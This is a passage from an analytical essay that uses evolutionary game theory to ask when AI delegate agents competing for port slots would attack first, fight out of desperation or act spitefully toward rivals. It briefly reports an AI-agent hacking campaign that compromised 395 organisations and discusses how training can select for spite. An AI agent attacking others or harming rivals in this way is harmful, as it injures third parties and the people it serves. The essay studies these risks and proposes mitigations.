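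A delegate at the port could face both conditions. A complaint might freeze its account before it can respond, and its principal might replace any delegate that gains nothing.

### What the first blow is worth

Suppose that two animals in the 1973 simulation take turns attacking until one gets hurt, and let p be the chance that a single attack injures. The one that moves first wins at once with probability p. If both miss, which has probability (1 − p)², they are back where they started. Its overall chance of winning, W, therefore satisfies W = p + (1 − p)²W, which gives

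W = 1/(2 − p)

The first attacker wins only 53% of the time when p = 0.10, but 91% of the time when p = 0.90. A Hawk always strikes first against a Retaliator, because a Retaliator attacks only after being attacked. At p = 0.90, the Hawk would earn about 64 points per contest, more than twice the 29 that Retaliators earn against one another, so Hawks would spread.

A Hawk population is stable only if it also keeps out Mice. In Maynard Smith and Price's program, a Mouse fled before an attack could injure it, so it earned 19.5 points against a Hawk however dangerous the weapons were. Hawks fighting each other would average about −10 points at p = 0.90, so Mice would still spread unless the opening attack could also injure a Mouse that tries to flee, an assumption that Maynard Smith and Price did not spell out.

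Maynard Smith and Price suspected that few species have such dangerous weapons, because kin selection (selection for traits that help relatives) would act against them. The comparison with war was probably deliberate. Leimar and McNamara (2023) trace the Retaliator to Cold War theories in which the threat of retaliation keeps both sides from escalating (*Game theory in biology*). Price knew these theories well and had a contract for a book on the Cold War, which he never finished.

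### A model of the first strike

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. It adds a first-strike probability, s, to the hawk-dove game. This is the chance that an opening attack disables a delegate that has not attacked, before it can withdraw or fight back. A disabled delegate loses C, and the attacker takes the prize. If the attack fails, a Dove withdraws unhurt and a Retaliator fights back on equal terms. Two Hawks attack at the same time, so neither strikes first and each still averages (V − C)/2.

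With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoffs are

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Hawk earns | −3 | 4 | 7s − 3 |
| A Dove earns | −10s | 2 | 2 |
| A Retaliator earns | −3 − 7s | 2 | 2 |

A rare Hawk does better than the Retaliators around it if

sV + (1 − s)(V − C)/2 > V/2

which simplifies to s > C/(V + C), or 0.71 in the running example. Below that value, too many Retaliators survive the first blow for attacking to pay.

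In a population of Hawks, a rare Dove earns −sC on average, while the Hawks earn (V − C)/2. The Dove does worse if s > (C − V)/(2C), which is 0.30 here. Without fast attacks, Doves could spread among Hawks because giving way was safe, but a fast enough attack removes that safety. When s exceeds one half, Doves can't spread however high the penalty for losing a fight, because a Dove then gets hurt more often than a Hawk, which loses half its fights with other Hawks.

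Retaliators do even worse in a Hawk population. They fight as often as Hawks but lose some of those fights before they can strike back, so any s above zero prevents rare Retaliators from spreading.

When s is between 0.30 and 0.71, a population of Hawks and a population of Retaliators can each resist a few newcomers of the other kind, so which one lasts depends on the starting mix. With only these two dispositions present, Hawks take over if their starting share is above 1 − s(V + C)/C, which is 1 − 1.4s here.

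| First-strike probability (s) | Hawks replace Retaliators if they start above | Share of Hawks in a stable mix with Doves | Average payoff in that mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 86% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 67% | −0.7 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 100% | −3 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 100% | −3 |
| 0.7 | 2% | 100% | −3 |
| 0.8 | any share | 100% | −3 |

A first strike does a lot of damage even when it is far from reliable. When it works only one time in five, Hawks and Doves settle at an equilibrium where both would be better off not taking part.

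Neutral drift is also more dangerous in this model. A Hawk among Retaliators and Doves gains whenever it meets a Dove or its attack disables a Retaliator. If Doves make up a share d of the population, this happens with probability d + (1 − d)s, and Hawks spread once that probability exceeds C/(V + C). Doves must drift up to 71% of the population before Hawks can return when s = 0, but only to 43% when s = 0.5.

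Both thresholds fall when losing does less harm (a lower C), so selection can then favour a weaker first strike. If C is 20, Hawks need s above 0.83 to invade Retaliators and above 0.40 to keep out Doves. If C is 5, the thresholds are 0.56 and 0.10.

The model leaves out some things that would help restrained agents. A victim that recovers may retaliate at the next meeting, and a port authority may punish the attacker. In the model, an attacker that disables its target loses nothing by it, then or later.

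### When the loser has no future

In the hawk-dove game, C is how much worse off an animal is if it fights and loses than if it retreats. C is therefore zero if an animal loses as many points by retreating as it does from a serious injury. Maynard Smith and Price also considered the opposite change, raising the penalty for injury from 100 points to 500, which would suit a long-lived species with many chances to mate. In the two-disposition game, with 60 points for winning, this would cut the stable share of Hawks from 60% to 12%.

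A costly retreat undermines Retaliators as well as Doves. Extend the first-strike model so that the prize cannot be divided and a delegate that leaves without it loses L. Two restrained delegates settle the matter harmlessly, perhaps by tossing a coin, and average (V − L)/2. Hawks can then invade Retaliators if

s > (C − L)/(V + C)

This threshold is 0.71 when L is 0, as before, and falls to 0.36 when L is 5. When L equals C, any first-strike advantage is enough, because two restrained delegates then do no better on average than two Hawks. A Hawk population also becomes stable at any s once L exceeds 3, because a Dove that always gives way then loses more than a Hawk does by fighting.

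Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, studied the same question with a model in which contestants learn about their relative strength as they fight, until one gives up or dies. They found that the outcome depends strongly on the value of the prize relative to the value of the future.

A stripped-down calculation gives the reason. Let F be what an animal can expect from the rest of its life, and suppose that losing a fight means death. Withdrawing leaves it with F. Fighting leaves it with V + F if it wins, which has probability p, and nothing otherwise. It does better by fighting if

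p > F/(V + F)

For a prize of 4, an animal whose future is worth 10 needs a 71% chance of winning to make fighting worthwhile. If its future is worth 1, it needs a 20% chance, and if it has no future, any chance is enough. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) had given an equivalent rule for when the weaker of two unequal contestants should fight, with C in place of F, the value of the animal's future.

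Animals that fight to the death mostly fit this account. When several honeybee queens emerge in a colony, at most one can inherit it, and they kill each other even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps fight dangerously over the females in their fig, and injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. Leimar and McNamara add male bowl and doily spiders, which fight over females' webs that are hard to find. A model of this kind fitted the data on these spiders' fights, including whether they ended in lethal injury or surrender. *Steinernema* worms, which develop and breed inside a dead insect, also kill rivals. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* notes two further conditions that favour such fights: the prize is concentrated in one place, and the rivals cannot leave.

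Leimar and McNamara conclude that an animal's prospects for future reproduction determine how dangerous fights become, and that the threat of retaliation, which Maynard Smith and Price emphasised, is not crucial. The evolution of weapons fits this view. In many species, short, sharp horns or fangs have evolved into large structures used mainly for display and pushing contests, whereas the stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps have become efficient at killing.

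In the hawk-dove game, though, restraint requires both a threat of retaliation and a future worth protecting. An attacker risks C, the harm from losing a fight, only if its opponent fights back, and the size of C depends on how much the attacker has left to lose.

### Owners and desperados

Some animals avoid fights over territory without testing each other. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that a rule they called Bourgeois could produce this. An animal following it fights if it owns the territory and withdraws if it is the intruder. If each animal is owner and intruder equally often, Bourgeois animals average 2 against each other in the running example. A Hawk facing Bourgeois opponents averages 0.5, because it earns 4 as an owner, when the intruder withdraws, and −3 as an intruder, when the owner fights. Against the same opponents, a Dove averages 1 and a Retaliator −0.5.

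Bourgeois therefore beats every alternative outright, so Doves cannot drift in as they do among Retaliators. It is also more stable against first strikes, because an owner does not wait for the intruder to attack. In the first-strike model, Bourgeois is stable at any s if intruders can leave before the owner's attack reaches them. If they can't, it is stable only when s is below 0.30.

At the port, the rule could be that whoever claims a slot first defends it and latecomers drop their claims. The opposite rule, under which latecomers fight and first claimants yield, is just as stable in the model, because the meaning of the roles doesn't affect the result as long as both sides can tell who has which.

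Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that V and C depend on how everyone else behaves. If all animals respect ownership, an owner keeps its territory for a long time, which makes V high. An animal without a territory will hardly ever get one by waiting, so it loses almost nothing by fighting and dying, which makes C low. Bourgeois is stable only if V is less than C, but widespread obedience to it raises V and lowers C.

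An intruder that will otherwise leave no offspring should fight a territory's owner even with a small chance of winning, so greater strength does not protect owners from attack. Grafen called this the desperado effect. It arises when territories last, animals need one to breed and vacancies are rare.

Any rule that makes the same individuals lose every time has this problem, including one that favours larger adults. A rule that favours older animals avoids it, because the young can expect to be old one day. Grafen concluded that the Bourgeois strategy can settle only contests that matter little to the animals' lifetime success. For example, a male lion may respect another's claim to one female because he will have other chances.

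Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, replied that desperation alone does not explain who should fight harder, because an owner about to lose its territory is just as desperate. They also extended Grafen's reasoning by pointing out that if animals without territories fight a lot, many of them die. The survivors then have fewer competitors for each vacancy, so waiting becomes a better option.

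Kokko and colleagues' model tracked births, deaths and vacancies instead of fixing V and C. Starting from a population in which everyone always fought, they tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fight risks and rates of meeting owners. In 592 cases the population evolved to respect ownership, with owners always defending and intruders backing off at least some of the time. In 398 cases everyone went on fighting. The reverse rule, in which owners give way to intruders, evolved in only 10 cases. This fits its rarity in nature, since they knew of just two examples.

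The 398 cases show that Grafen's desperados are a real possibility, though random combinations are weak evidence of how common desperados are in nature. Constant fighting was most likely where animals without territories died young, owners lived long, opportunities were scarce and fights were not very deadly. Sharing without any aggression was never stable.

### Can an opening attack stop an AI agent from replying?

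Research on AI and cyberattacks mostly concerns the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes as how much each side has to invest to win. The defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. But an attack can succeed and still leave the victim able to hit back. For example, nobody can reliably defend a city against nuclear missiles, yet a first strike is unattractive as long as the other side's submarines survive. Evidence about break-ins is therefore only indirect evidence about s.

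Speed probably raises s. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks" that take minutes instead of weeks and compromise systems before human defenders can respond. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes such a campaign using figures from the security company GreyNoise. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management servers. The agents started with an empty workspace and made their first break-in less than four hours later. The next morning they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and by the end they had compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. A delegate that needs a person's approval to fight back could not have done so in 26 seconds. However, the victims were not the attacker's rivals, and the figures don't show how many could have retaliated later.

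Attacks that are easy to notice should lower s, because they give the target time to act. According to a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the best public models went in eighteen months from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Their attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect, but the target's advantage may be temporary. In December 2026 the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that continued progress changes the risks for every organisation.

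AI agents can keep copies of themselves in several places, a defence that animals lack. Suppose that a delegate has k copies, each able to strike back, and that an attack disables each one independently with probability 0.9. The chance of disabling them all, s, is then 0.9 to the power k. Four copies reduce s to 0.66, which is low enough for Retaliators to resist Hawks in the running example, and twelve reduce it to 0.28.

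Identical copies are unlikely to fail independently, though, because they share the same flaws and may share the same passwords. If there is a 40% chance that one flaw disables every copy, s cannot fall below 0.4 however many copies there are. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when AI models broke into real systems during security tests in summer 2026, they mostly used basic methods, including reusing exposed credentials. Copies that run different software under separate accounts would therefore protect a delegate better than a larger number of identical copies.

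Evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is mixed. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, and so expects AI-enabled attacks to grow. Martin also notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied large US technology firms that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. The number exploited did not change, so the share fell because defenders found many more flaws before attackers used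 them, not because attackers succeeded less often.

Firms without access got no such help. If two sides have unequal access to defensive AI, s differs between them, and the better-protected side can attack with less fear of being struck first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protection before advanced offensive tools become widely available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that software built to find flaws for defenders may also help attackers, and that the balance between attack and defence can shift unpredictably.

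A new weapon may matter most before defences against it develop. *The Coevolution of Weapons and Aggression* (Feldman 1995), a master's project, simulated creatures whose natural weapons and defences evolved together. Aggressive creatures usually had no advantage. When Feldman added technological weapons that no defence had evolved against, aggressive creatures that had one quickly took over and hunted the others to extinction. The simulation gave these weapons a large advantage by design, so it illustrates the danger of a sudden lead but doesn't show how likely one is.

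States face a similar problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the fear that advanced AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligent system used them. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

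Under selection, delegates that attack first spread only if attacking first actually gives them an advantage, whatever anyone believes about s. Fear can still have an effect, because principals who overestimate s may install such delegates. When s is between 0.30 and 0.71, enough of these principals could push the share of Hawks past the tipping point, after which attacking first would actually be an advantage.

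### What does an AI agent lose in a fight?

An AI agent's C is the amount by which defeat lowers its chance of being kept or copied. This can be small even if the agent is deleted. If its principal restores it from a backup the next day, the agent has lost only a day's work, and its disposition is as common as before.

Backups can therefore favour either restraint or aggression, depending on when they become available. A spare copy that takes over immediately can fight back during the same contest, so it lowers s. An archived copy restored the next day is too late to fight back, but it lowers C for its owner, which makes attacking less risky. Suppose s is 0.6 and C is 10, so Retaliators can keep Hawks out. If archived backups halve C, the threshold for s falls from 0.71 to 0.56, and Hawks can spread.

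Selection acts on averages, so deletions can matter as much to a widely used set-up as to a rare one. If each defeat permanently removes one copy, a set-up that loses 10% of its copies in fights shrinks by 10%, whether it began with fifty copies or fifty thousand.

How principals treat delegates that win nothing may matter even more. If traders replace every delegate that fails to win a slot, those that yield disappear as surely as those that fight and lose, while some of those that fight win and stay. The traders will have unintentionally recreated the single decisive battle of the 1973 paper. This selection happens even if a delegate's program has no information about the rule and no goal of surviving. If traders instead judged delegates on a year's results, delegates would have more to lose in each dispute.

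The desperado effect could arise in the same way. Short claims on delivery slots resemble patches of sunlight, which butterflies can leave to others because new ones soon appear. If the port instead gave permanent slots to the first delegates to arrive, later delegates would have no reason to respect those claims. A disposition could then spread that makes delegates yield while they have other prospects but attack when they are about to be withdrawn.

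The feedback that Kokko and colleagues described may be weaker among AI agents. In their model, waiting became worthwhile because fighting killed off competitors. A trader can replace a deleted delegate within minutes, so the queue for vacant slots might not get shorter. This is an inference from how cheaply people can make new agents, and it would be weaker if accounts were limited or each agent were expensive to run.

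### Prizes that only one side can have

Restraint is advantageous partly because two restrained delegates can share the prize. But in competition for a monopoly or a decisive technological lead, whoever comes second may get nothing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) modelled two rivals deciding when to deploy advanced AI. The first to deploy takes the prize, but a failure could cause a catastrophe that harms both.

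In Tan's model, even a large possible catastrophe does not make the rivals wait, because each would suffer it whether it deployed first or its rival did. The loss is the same in both options, so it cancels out when a rival compares them. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which both race to deploy even though the expected outcome is negative. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

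Deploying first differs from attacking, and Tan's rivals calculate, whereas delegates are simply copied or removed. But losses that all delegates share equally don't affect selection either. Suppose every fight at the port slows the arbitration system and lowers every delegate's payoff by the same amount, including the payoffs of those that never fight. The population's average payoff then falls by that amount too, so selection favours the same dispositions as before.

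The catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will race whatever one does. Tan contrasts the model with earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. In their model, the two sides choose whether to race before a race begins. If holding back makes the other side less likely to race, the catastrophe no longer cancels out.

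Tan proposes two remedies: making each developer liable for the harm it causes, and requiring the winner to share the prize. The first-strike model allows a rough test of sharing. Suppose that the winner must hand a fraction z of the prize to the loser. Hawks can then invade Retaliators only if

s > C/(V + C − 2zV)

In the running example, the threshold is 0.71 with no sharing and 0.83 if the loser gets a quarter. The threshold reaches 1 if the loser gets half, so even an opening attack that always works earns no more than restraint.

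## Do small populations reward harming rivals?

When principals copy whichever delegates do best, a delegate can get ahead by earning more or by making its rivals earn less. Harming a rival hardly helps in a market of thousands, because it barely changes the average earnings of the delegate's rivals. In a market of three or four, a delegate can get ahead by accepting a loss if a rival loses more. Biologists call this spite. The word describes the effect of the behaviour, so an agent can be spiteful in this sense without wanting to hurt anyone.

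Suppose that an agent can give up an amount c to make one rival lose h. In a population of N agents, the average payoff of the other N − 1 falls by h/(N − 1), so the agent gains on them if

h > (N − 1)c

When two agents compete, one improves its position by harming the other if the other loses more than it does, but when eleven compete, the harmed rival has to lose more than ten times as much as the agent that harms it.

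### Why the standard test needs a large population

Maynard Smith's test for an ESS assumes that newcomers and residents face the same mix of opponents. This is exactly true only in an infinite population, because no agent can meet itself. If one Dove and three Hawks share a port, the Dove meets only Hawks, while each Hawk meets the Dove in a third of its encounters. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, credits Riley and Vickery with showing that this difference can let a newcomer invade a finite population that passes the test.

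Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, proposed a definition that allows for this. If N − 1 agents use strategy I and one uses J, then on average

- the J player earns E(J, I)
- each I player earns [E(I, J) + (N − 2)E(I, I)]/(N − 1)

Strategy I is stable if no alternative J earns more than the I players do. A spiteful newcomer can overtake the residents by lowering E(I, J), which is what a resident earns against it, even if its own payoff falls too. As N grows, E(I, J) carries less weight, and the condition approaches the familiar requirement that E(J, I) must not exceed E(I, I).

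Now let one Dove enter a port where everyone else is a Hawk. The Dove earns 0. Each Hawk earns V when it meets the Dove and (V − C)/2 when it meets any of the other N − 2 Hawks. The Dove does better if the Hawks' average is negative, which simplifies to

V/C < (N − 2)/N

In the running example, V/C is 0.4. The right-hand side is 0 for two delegates, 0.33 for three and 0.5 for four, so Hawks resist Doves when N is 2 or 3 but not when it is 4 or more. If all three delegates are Hawks, each averages −3. If one stopped fighting, its payoff would rise to 0, but each rival's would rise to 0.5, so it would come last.

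With four or more delegates, Schaffer's definition gives a mixed strategy that attacks with probability (V/C) × N/(N − 2), which is always more than V/C. The table shows this probability for the running example, along with the average payoff when everyone uses it. The last column applies the same definition to the first-strike model.

| Delegates (N) | Stable rate of attack | Average payoff | Hawks invade Retaliators if s exceeds |
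|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | −3 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 80% | −1.2 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 67% | −0.2 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 41% | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Very many | 40% | 1.2 | 0.71 |

Fighting back still works in a small market if there is no first-strike advantage. A Hawk and the Retaliator it attacks both average −3, so the Hawk gets no advantage over its victim and falls behind any other Retaliators. But a first strike hurts the victim while helping the attacker. The threshold for s becomes C/(V + C) × (N − 2)/N, which in a market of four is half its usual value. An opening attack that works 40% of the time would be a winning policy among four Retaliators but not among a hundred.

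It is also harder for restraint to get started when there are few competitors. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) examined when a single tit-for-tat player is more likely than chance to take over a population of constant defectors. They used a standard Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs influenced copying only weakly. Pairs had to play more than 3 rounds on average in a large population, more than 6.75 in a population of four, and more than 10.5 in a population of three. With only two players, no number of rounds was enough, because a tit-for-tat player never outscores the defector it would have to replace. When payoffs influence copying more strongly, it is also hard for tit for tat to spread in very large populations, because the first tit-for-tat players rarely meet one another. Its chances are then best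 in populations of intermediate size.

### A strategy that never falls behind

*Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) calls a strategy insuperable if its user never earns less than the opponent on average, whatever the opponent does. Hawk is insuperable in the hawk-dove game because it ties with another Hawk and earns 4 against a Dove's 0. This is true regardless of C, the cost of losing a fight. If C rose from 10 to 1,000, two Hawks would do much worse against each other, but they would still tie on average.

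Chalub and Souza proved that every player in a symmetric two-player game has at least one insuperable strategy, though it often does not maximise the player's own payoff. If a population consists of one Hawk and one Dove, and payoffs alone decide who gets copied, the Hawk is certain to take over because the Dove earns nothing. They conclude that "In a small population, violence will be selected", but concede that evidence about population size and aggression is scarce. Animals in small populations are often related, which tends to make them less aggressive and may hide the effect.

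One calculation followed a single Hawk among Doves, with a prize of 3, a cost of 10 and payoffs that only weakly influenced copying. If payoffs made no difference, the Hawk's chance of eventually taking over a population of size N would be 1/N. Its calculated chance was higher than that in populations of up to 13 and lower in larger ones.

The reversal is an instance of the one-third law, which Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues derived in their 2004 paper. In a large population with weak selection, a newcomer is more likely than chance to take over if its type would earn more than the residents when it made up a third of the population. The intuition, according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), is that an invading type meets its own kind in about a third of its encounters and residents in the rest.

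In Chalub and Souza's example, when a third of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns 0.83 and a Dove earns 1, so selection in large populations works against a lone Hawk. In the running example, a Hawk earns 1.67 and a Dove earns 1.33 at the same share of Hawks, and a lone Hawk's chance of taking over stays above 1/N at every population size N. In large populations, selection favors a lone Hawk only when V/C is above 1/3.

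In the running example, a single Dove among Hawks has a better than 1/N chance of taking over only if there are at least six delegates. With four delegates, a single Dove earns more than the Hawks, but once there are two Doves, the Hawks earn more. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues therefore proposed that a strategy should count as stable in a finite population only if selection opposes both a newcomer's initial spread and its takeover. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) showed that for any finite population size, however large, there are plausible games in which selection opposes a newcomer's initial spread but favours its takeover.

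Spite can even make agents refuse to do something that would benefit them. Chalub and Souza discuss a game in which each player can put one unit into a common pot, which is multiplied by r and divided equally among all players. Suppose there are three players and r is 4. Each unit contributed returns 1.33 to the contributor, so contributing is profitable whatever the others do. If all three contribute, each makes a profit of 3. If one holds back, it makes 2.67 and the others make 1.67. The player that held back makes a third of a unit less than if it had contributed, but others will copy it because it makes a full unit more than they do.

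### Refusing a peaceful division

A Hawk attacks without being offered anything. Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, asked which peaceful offers agents would turn down if selection had shaped their decisions. They had small groups of states in mind, such as the Italian city states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Their model works as follows:

1. Chance sorts n players into pairs, and each pair has a prize worth 1.
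2. Each pair faces a given division of the prize, such as 30% and 70%, which the two players cannot renegotiate.
3. Each player accepts or refuses. A fight is more likely if one refuses, and more likely still if both do.
4. In a fight, each player chooses how much to spend and never gets it back. If the two are equally strong, a player's chance of winning is its share of their total spending.

Players who care only about their own payoff would each spend a quarter of the prize's value on a fight between equals. Each would win half the time and net a quarter of the prize on average, so they would accept any peaceful share at least that large.

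Selection in a finite population favours players who demand more. Using Schaffer's definition of evolutionary stability, Konrad and Morath found that the smallest share an evolutionarily stable player accepts from an equal is n/(4(n − 1)) in a population of n. Players spend the same amount if they fight.

| Players (n) | Smallest share accepted | Average payoff from a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
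| 4 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 28% | 22% |
| Very many | 25% | 25% |

In a population of four, a player who is offered 30% of the prize can expect 17% from fighting, so it loses 13 percentage points by refusing. Its rival loses 53 points, which lowers the average of the other three players by about 18, so refusing improves the player's position relative to them. With only two players, each would refuse 49% of the prize and fight, even though the fight uses up the whole prize on average.

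In the model, whether players in a small population fight depends on the offer. Equally strong players accept an even split at any population size, and Konrad and Morath stress that frequent fighting is no advantage in itself. With fewer players, the range of divisions that both sides will accept is narrower, and it shifts with their relative strength. If one player in a population of four is twice as strong as its opponent, it refuses anything below 52%, so even an equal split can lead to a fight. In a population of two, peace is possible only if the division exactly matches each side's chance of winning.

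Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave similarly. Konrad and Morath cite an experiment in which stronger players often refused an even split although fighting left them considerably worse off. In another, equally strong players turned down unfavourable divisions. One was a 30:70 split, where fighting cut both sides' expected payoffs to about 12%. But people may refuse such offers because they seem unfair, so the experiments don't show that selection in small groups is the cause.

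### Copying the most profitable firm

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, found a related effect in a model of firms that sell the same good at a price that falls as total output rises. After each period, every firm copies the output of whichever firm made the most profit, except when it occasionally tries an output at random. In the long run, the firms produce so much that the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and they make no profit.

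Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, used a version with three firms, no production costs and a price of 120 minus total output. The firms' combined profit is highest when each produces 20 and earns 1,200. At 30 each they earn 900, and no firm can do better by changing its output alone. If one of them raises its output to 35 anyway, the price drops from 30 to 25, its profit falls to 875 and its rivals' profits fall to 750 each. It earns less than before but is now the most profitable firm, so the others copy it, and all three end up with 525. A firm can keep getting ahead of its rivals by raising its output until each produces 40 and the price is zero.

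In theory this result is fragile. If one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs, it can remain the most profitable after a small change in its output in either direction, and the others will copy that change. Apesteguia and colleagues showed that output can then wander over the whole range. But when they tested this with 45 students in groups of three, a cost advantage made no significant difference. With or without it, the most common choice was 40, and profits were about 40% lower than at the equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its output alone. The students had not been told how their payoffs worked, but they saw what their rivals chose and earned. In earlier experiments, people who had just enough information to work out their own best choice settled close to the equilibrium, and they competed more fiercely when they could also see their rivals' results.

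Customers benefit from this kind of spite because they pay less, but no outsider benefits in this way from a fight over a delivery slot. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extended Vega-Redondo's result to several other games, including bargaining over how to divide something, the use of shared resources, and contests in which rivals spend resources to win a prize.

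Overproduction also differs from an attack on one opponent because it harms every rival at once. The firm in the example gave up 25 to make each rival lose 150. Such harm improves an agent's relative position however many rivals it has, as long as each rival loses more than the agent does. A delegate that could slow everyone else's claims at a small loss to itself would gain relative to them even in a market of thousands.

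### How many competitors do AI agents have?

Population size does matter for attacks on single opponents, and AI agents may be very numerous. If a port has 5,000 delegates and each trader compares results with another trader at random, the chance of being compared with the rival one has just harmed is 1 in 4,999, so spite brings almost no advantage.

But traders may not compare delegates at random. If k is the chance that a delegate is compared with the rival it harmed, selection favors spite when kh > c, and k can be high even in a large population. In one of Chalub and Souza's simulations, about 42,000 players met in random pairs, and one of each pair offered the other a share of 20 units. If the other refused, neither got anything. The player with the higher payoff then replaced its opponent. The survivors never offered more than half and never accepted less than half. Despite the size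 of the population, they behaved like Konrad and Morath's players in a population of two, because each player's survival depended on doing at least as well as its current opponent. Traders would be applying the same kind of selection if they judged each delegate by whether it had beaten the other side in its last dispute.

The number of competitors also depends on what people copy. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes each step of the Moran process as someone choosing a "teacher" to imitate. There may be thousands of teachers if traders imitate each other's prompts, but only three or four if they leave their agents' disposition to the underlying model and switch providers when results are poor.

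Having few models doesn't by itself reward aggression, because each model has many copies that can meet one another. Suppose three models have equal market shares, and two always attack while the third never does. If delegates deal only with delegates that run on other models, the restrained model's average payoff is 0 and the others' is 0.5, as in a market of three. If all delegates meet at random, the restrained model's delegates meet their own copies a third of the time, and their average payoff is 0.67, against −0.67 for each of the other models. The case for spite between models is therefore strongest where each provider's delegates mainly face those of its rivals.

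A large field can also contain few serious contenders. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that harming a random opponent matters less as a tournament grows, because that opponent probably wasn't a threat. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, each gains whatever the other loses.

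### Spite in AI training

Developers may also select for spite before they release a model. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define spite as a motive. They call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it intrinsically values frustrating what others want. Such an agent would count its rival's losses in a fight as a gain, so it would be less willing to settle.

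They suggest four ways in which training could produce this motive. The first, described above, is that when developers train several agents together and keep whichever scores highest, wanting to harm the others is a direct route to a high score. Spite could also make an agent's threats believable, so that others give in. A model could learn spite from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing. Finally, spite could arise by accident, when something the model learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

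Excessive revenge could survive training for the same reason that Doves can drift in among Retaliators. If agents keep the peace because each would punish an attack forever, no agent attacks and none carries out the punishment. Training therefore doesn't select against the punishment, even if it is far too harsh.

Macé and colleagues' most direct proposal is to select agents on their absolute scores instead of their rank. Principals could do the same by keeping any delegate that earned enough, whatever its rivals earned. In the market for arithmetic answers, this rule determined which agents were removed but not which were copied. Macé and colleagues also suggest using fewer training games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, rewarding agents for benefiting others, and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data.

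These proposals rest on argument, and Macé and colleagues are not confident that the proposals would work on a system whose goals had gone wrong in other ways. Developers would also need a way to tell spite from justified punishment, since an agent that never punishes anyone invites attack. An agent known for lacking spite might get worse offers from its rivals, though Macé and colleagues expect the effect to be small.

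Oesterheld's solution is for the tournament organiser to split the entrants into two groups, have each agent play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. No agent then gains by lowering an opponent's score. But each agent faces about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable. Outsiders might also bring the incentive back by merging the two rankings.

Traders could do something similar by comparing their delegates with delegates at another port. Because the delegates being compared would never meet, Maynard Smith's original test would apply even in a market of four. The stable rate of attack would then fall from 80% to 40%, but no lower.

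## What changes when agents can be copied and their dispositions read?

In most of the models so far, delegates meet at random and learn about an opponent only by dealing with it. But a firm can run a hundred copies of one AI delegate, and those copies may meet one another often, which favours restraint. Rivals may also be able to read a delegate's prompt, code or record of past disputes, and choose their response before anyone attacks. The effect of this depends on which side adjusts to the other.

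### Meeting one's own copy

*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) describes encounters between relatives in a standard way. If a share f of the population has a certain disposition, an agent with that disposition meets another that shares it with probability r + (1 − r)f. The assortment, r, ranges from 0, where meetings are random, to 1, where agents meet only those with the same disposition.

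Being common does not raise r. If a tenth of all delegates are copies of one another and meetings are random, a tenth of their opponents are copies, but r is still 0. If r were 0.2, 28% of their opponents would be copies. Only meetings between copies beyond those expected by chance matter, because Hawks and Doves face the same share of Hawks when meetings are random.

Let h again be the share of Hawks in the running example (V = 4, C = 10). Then

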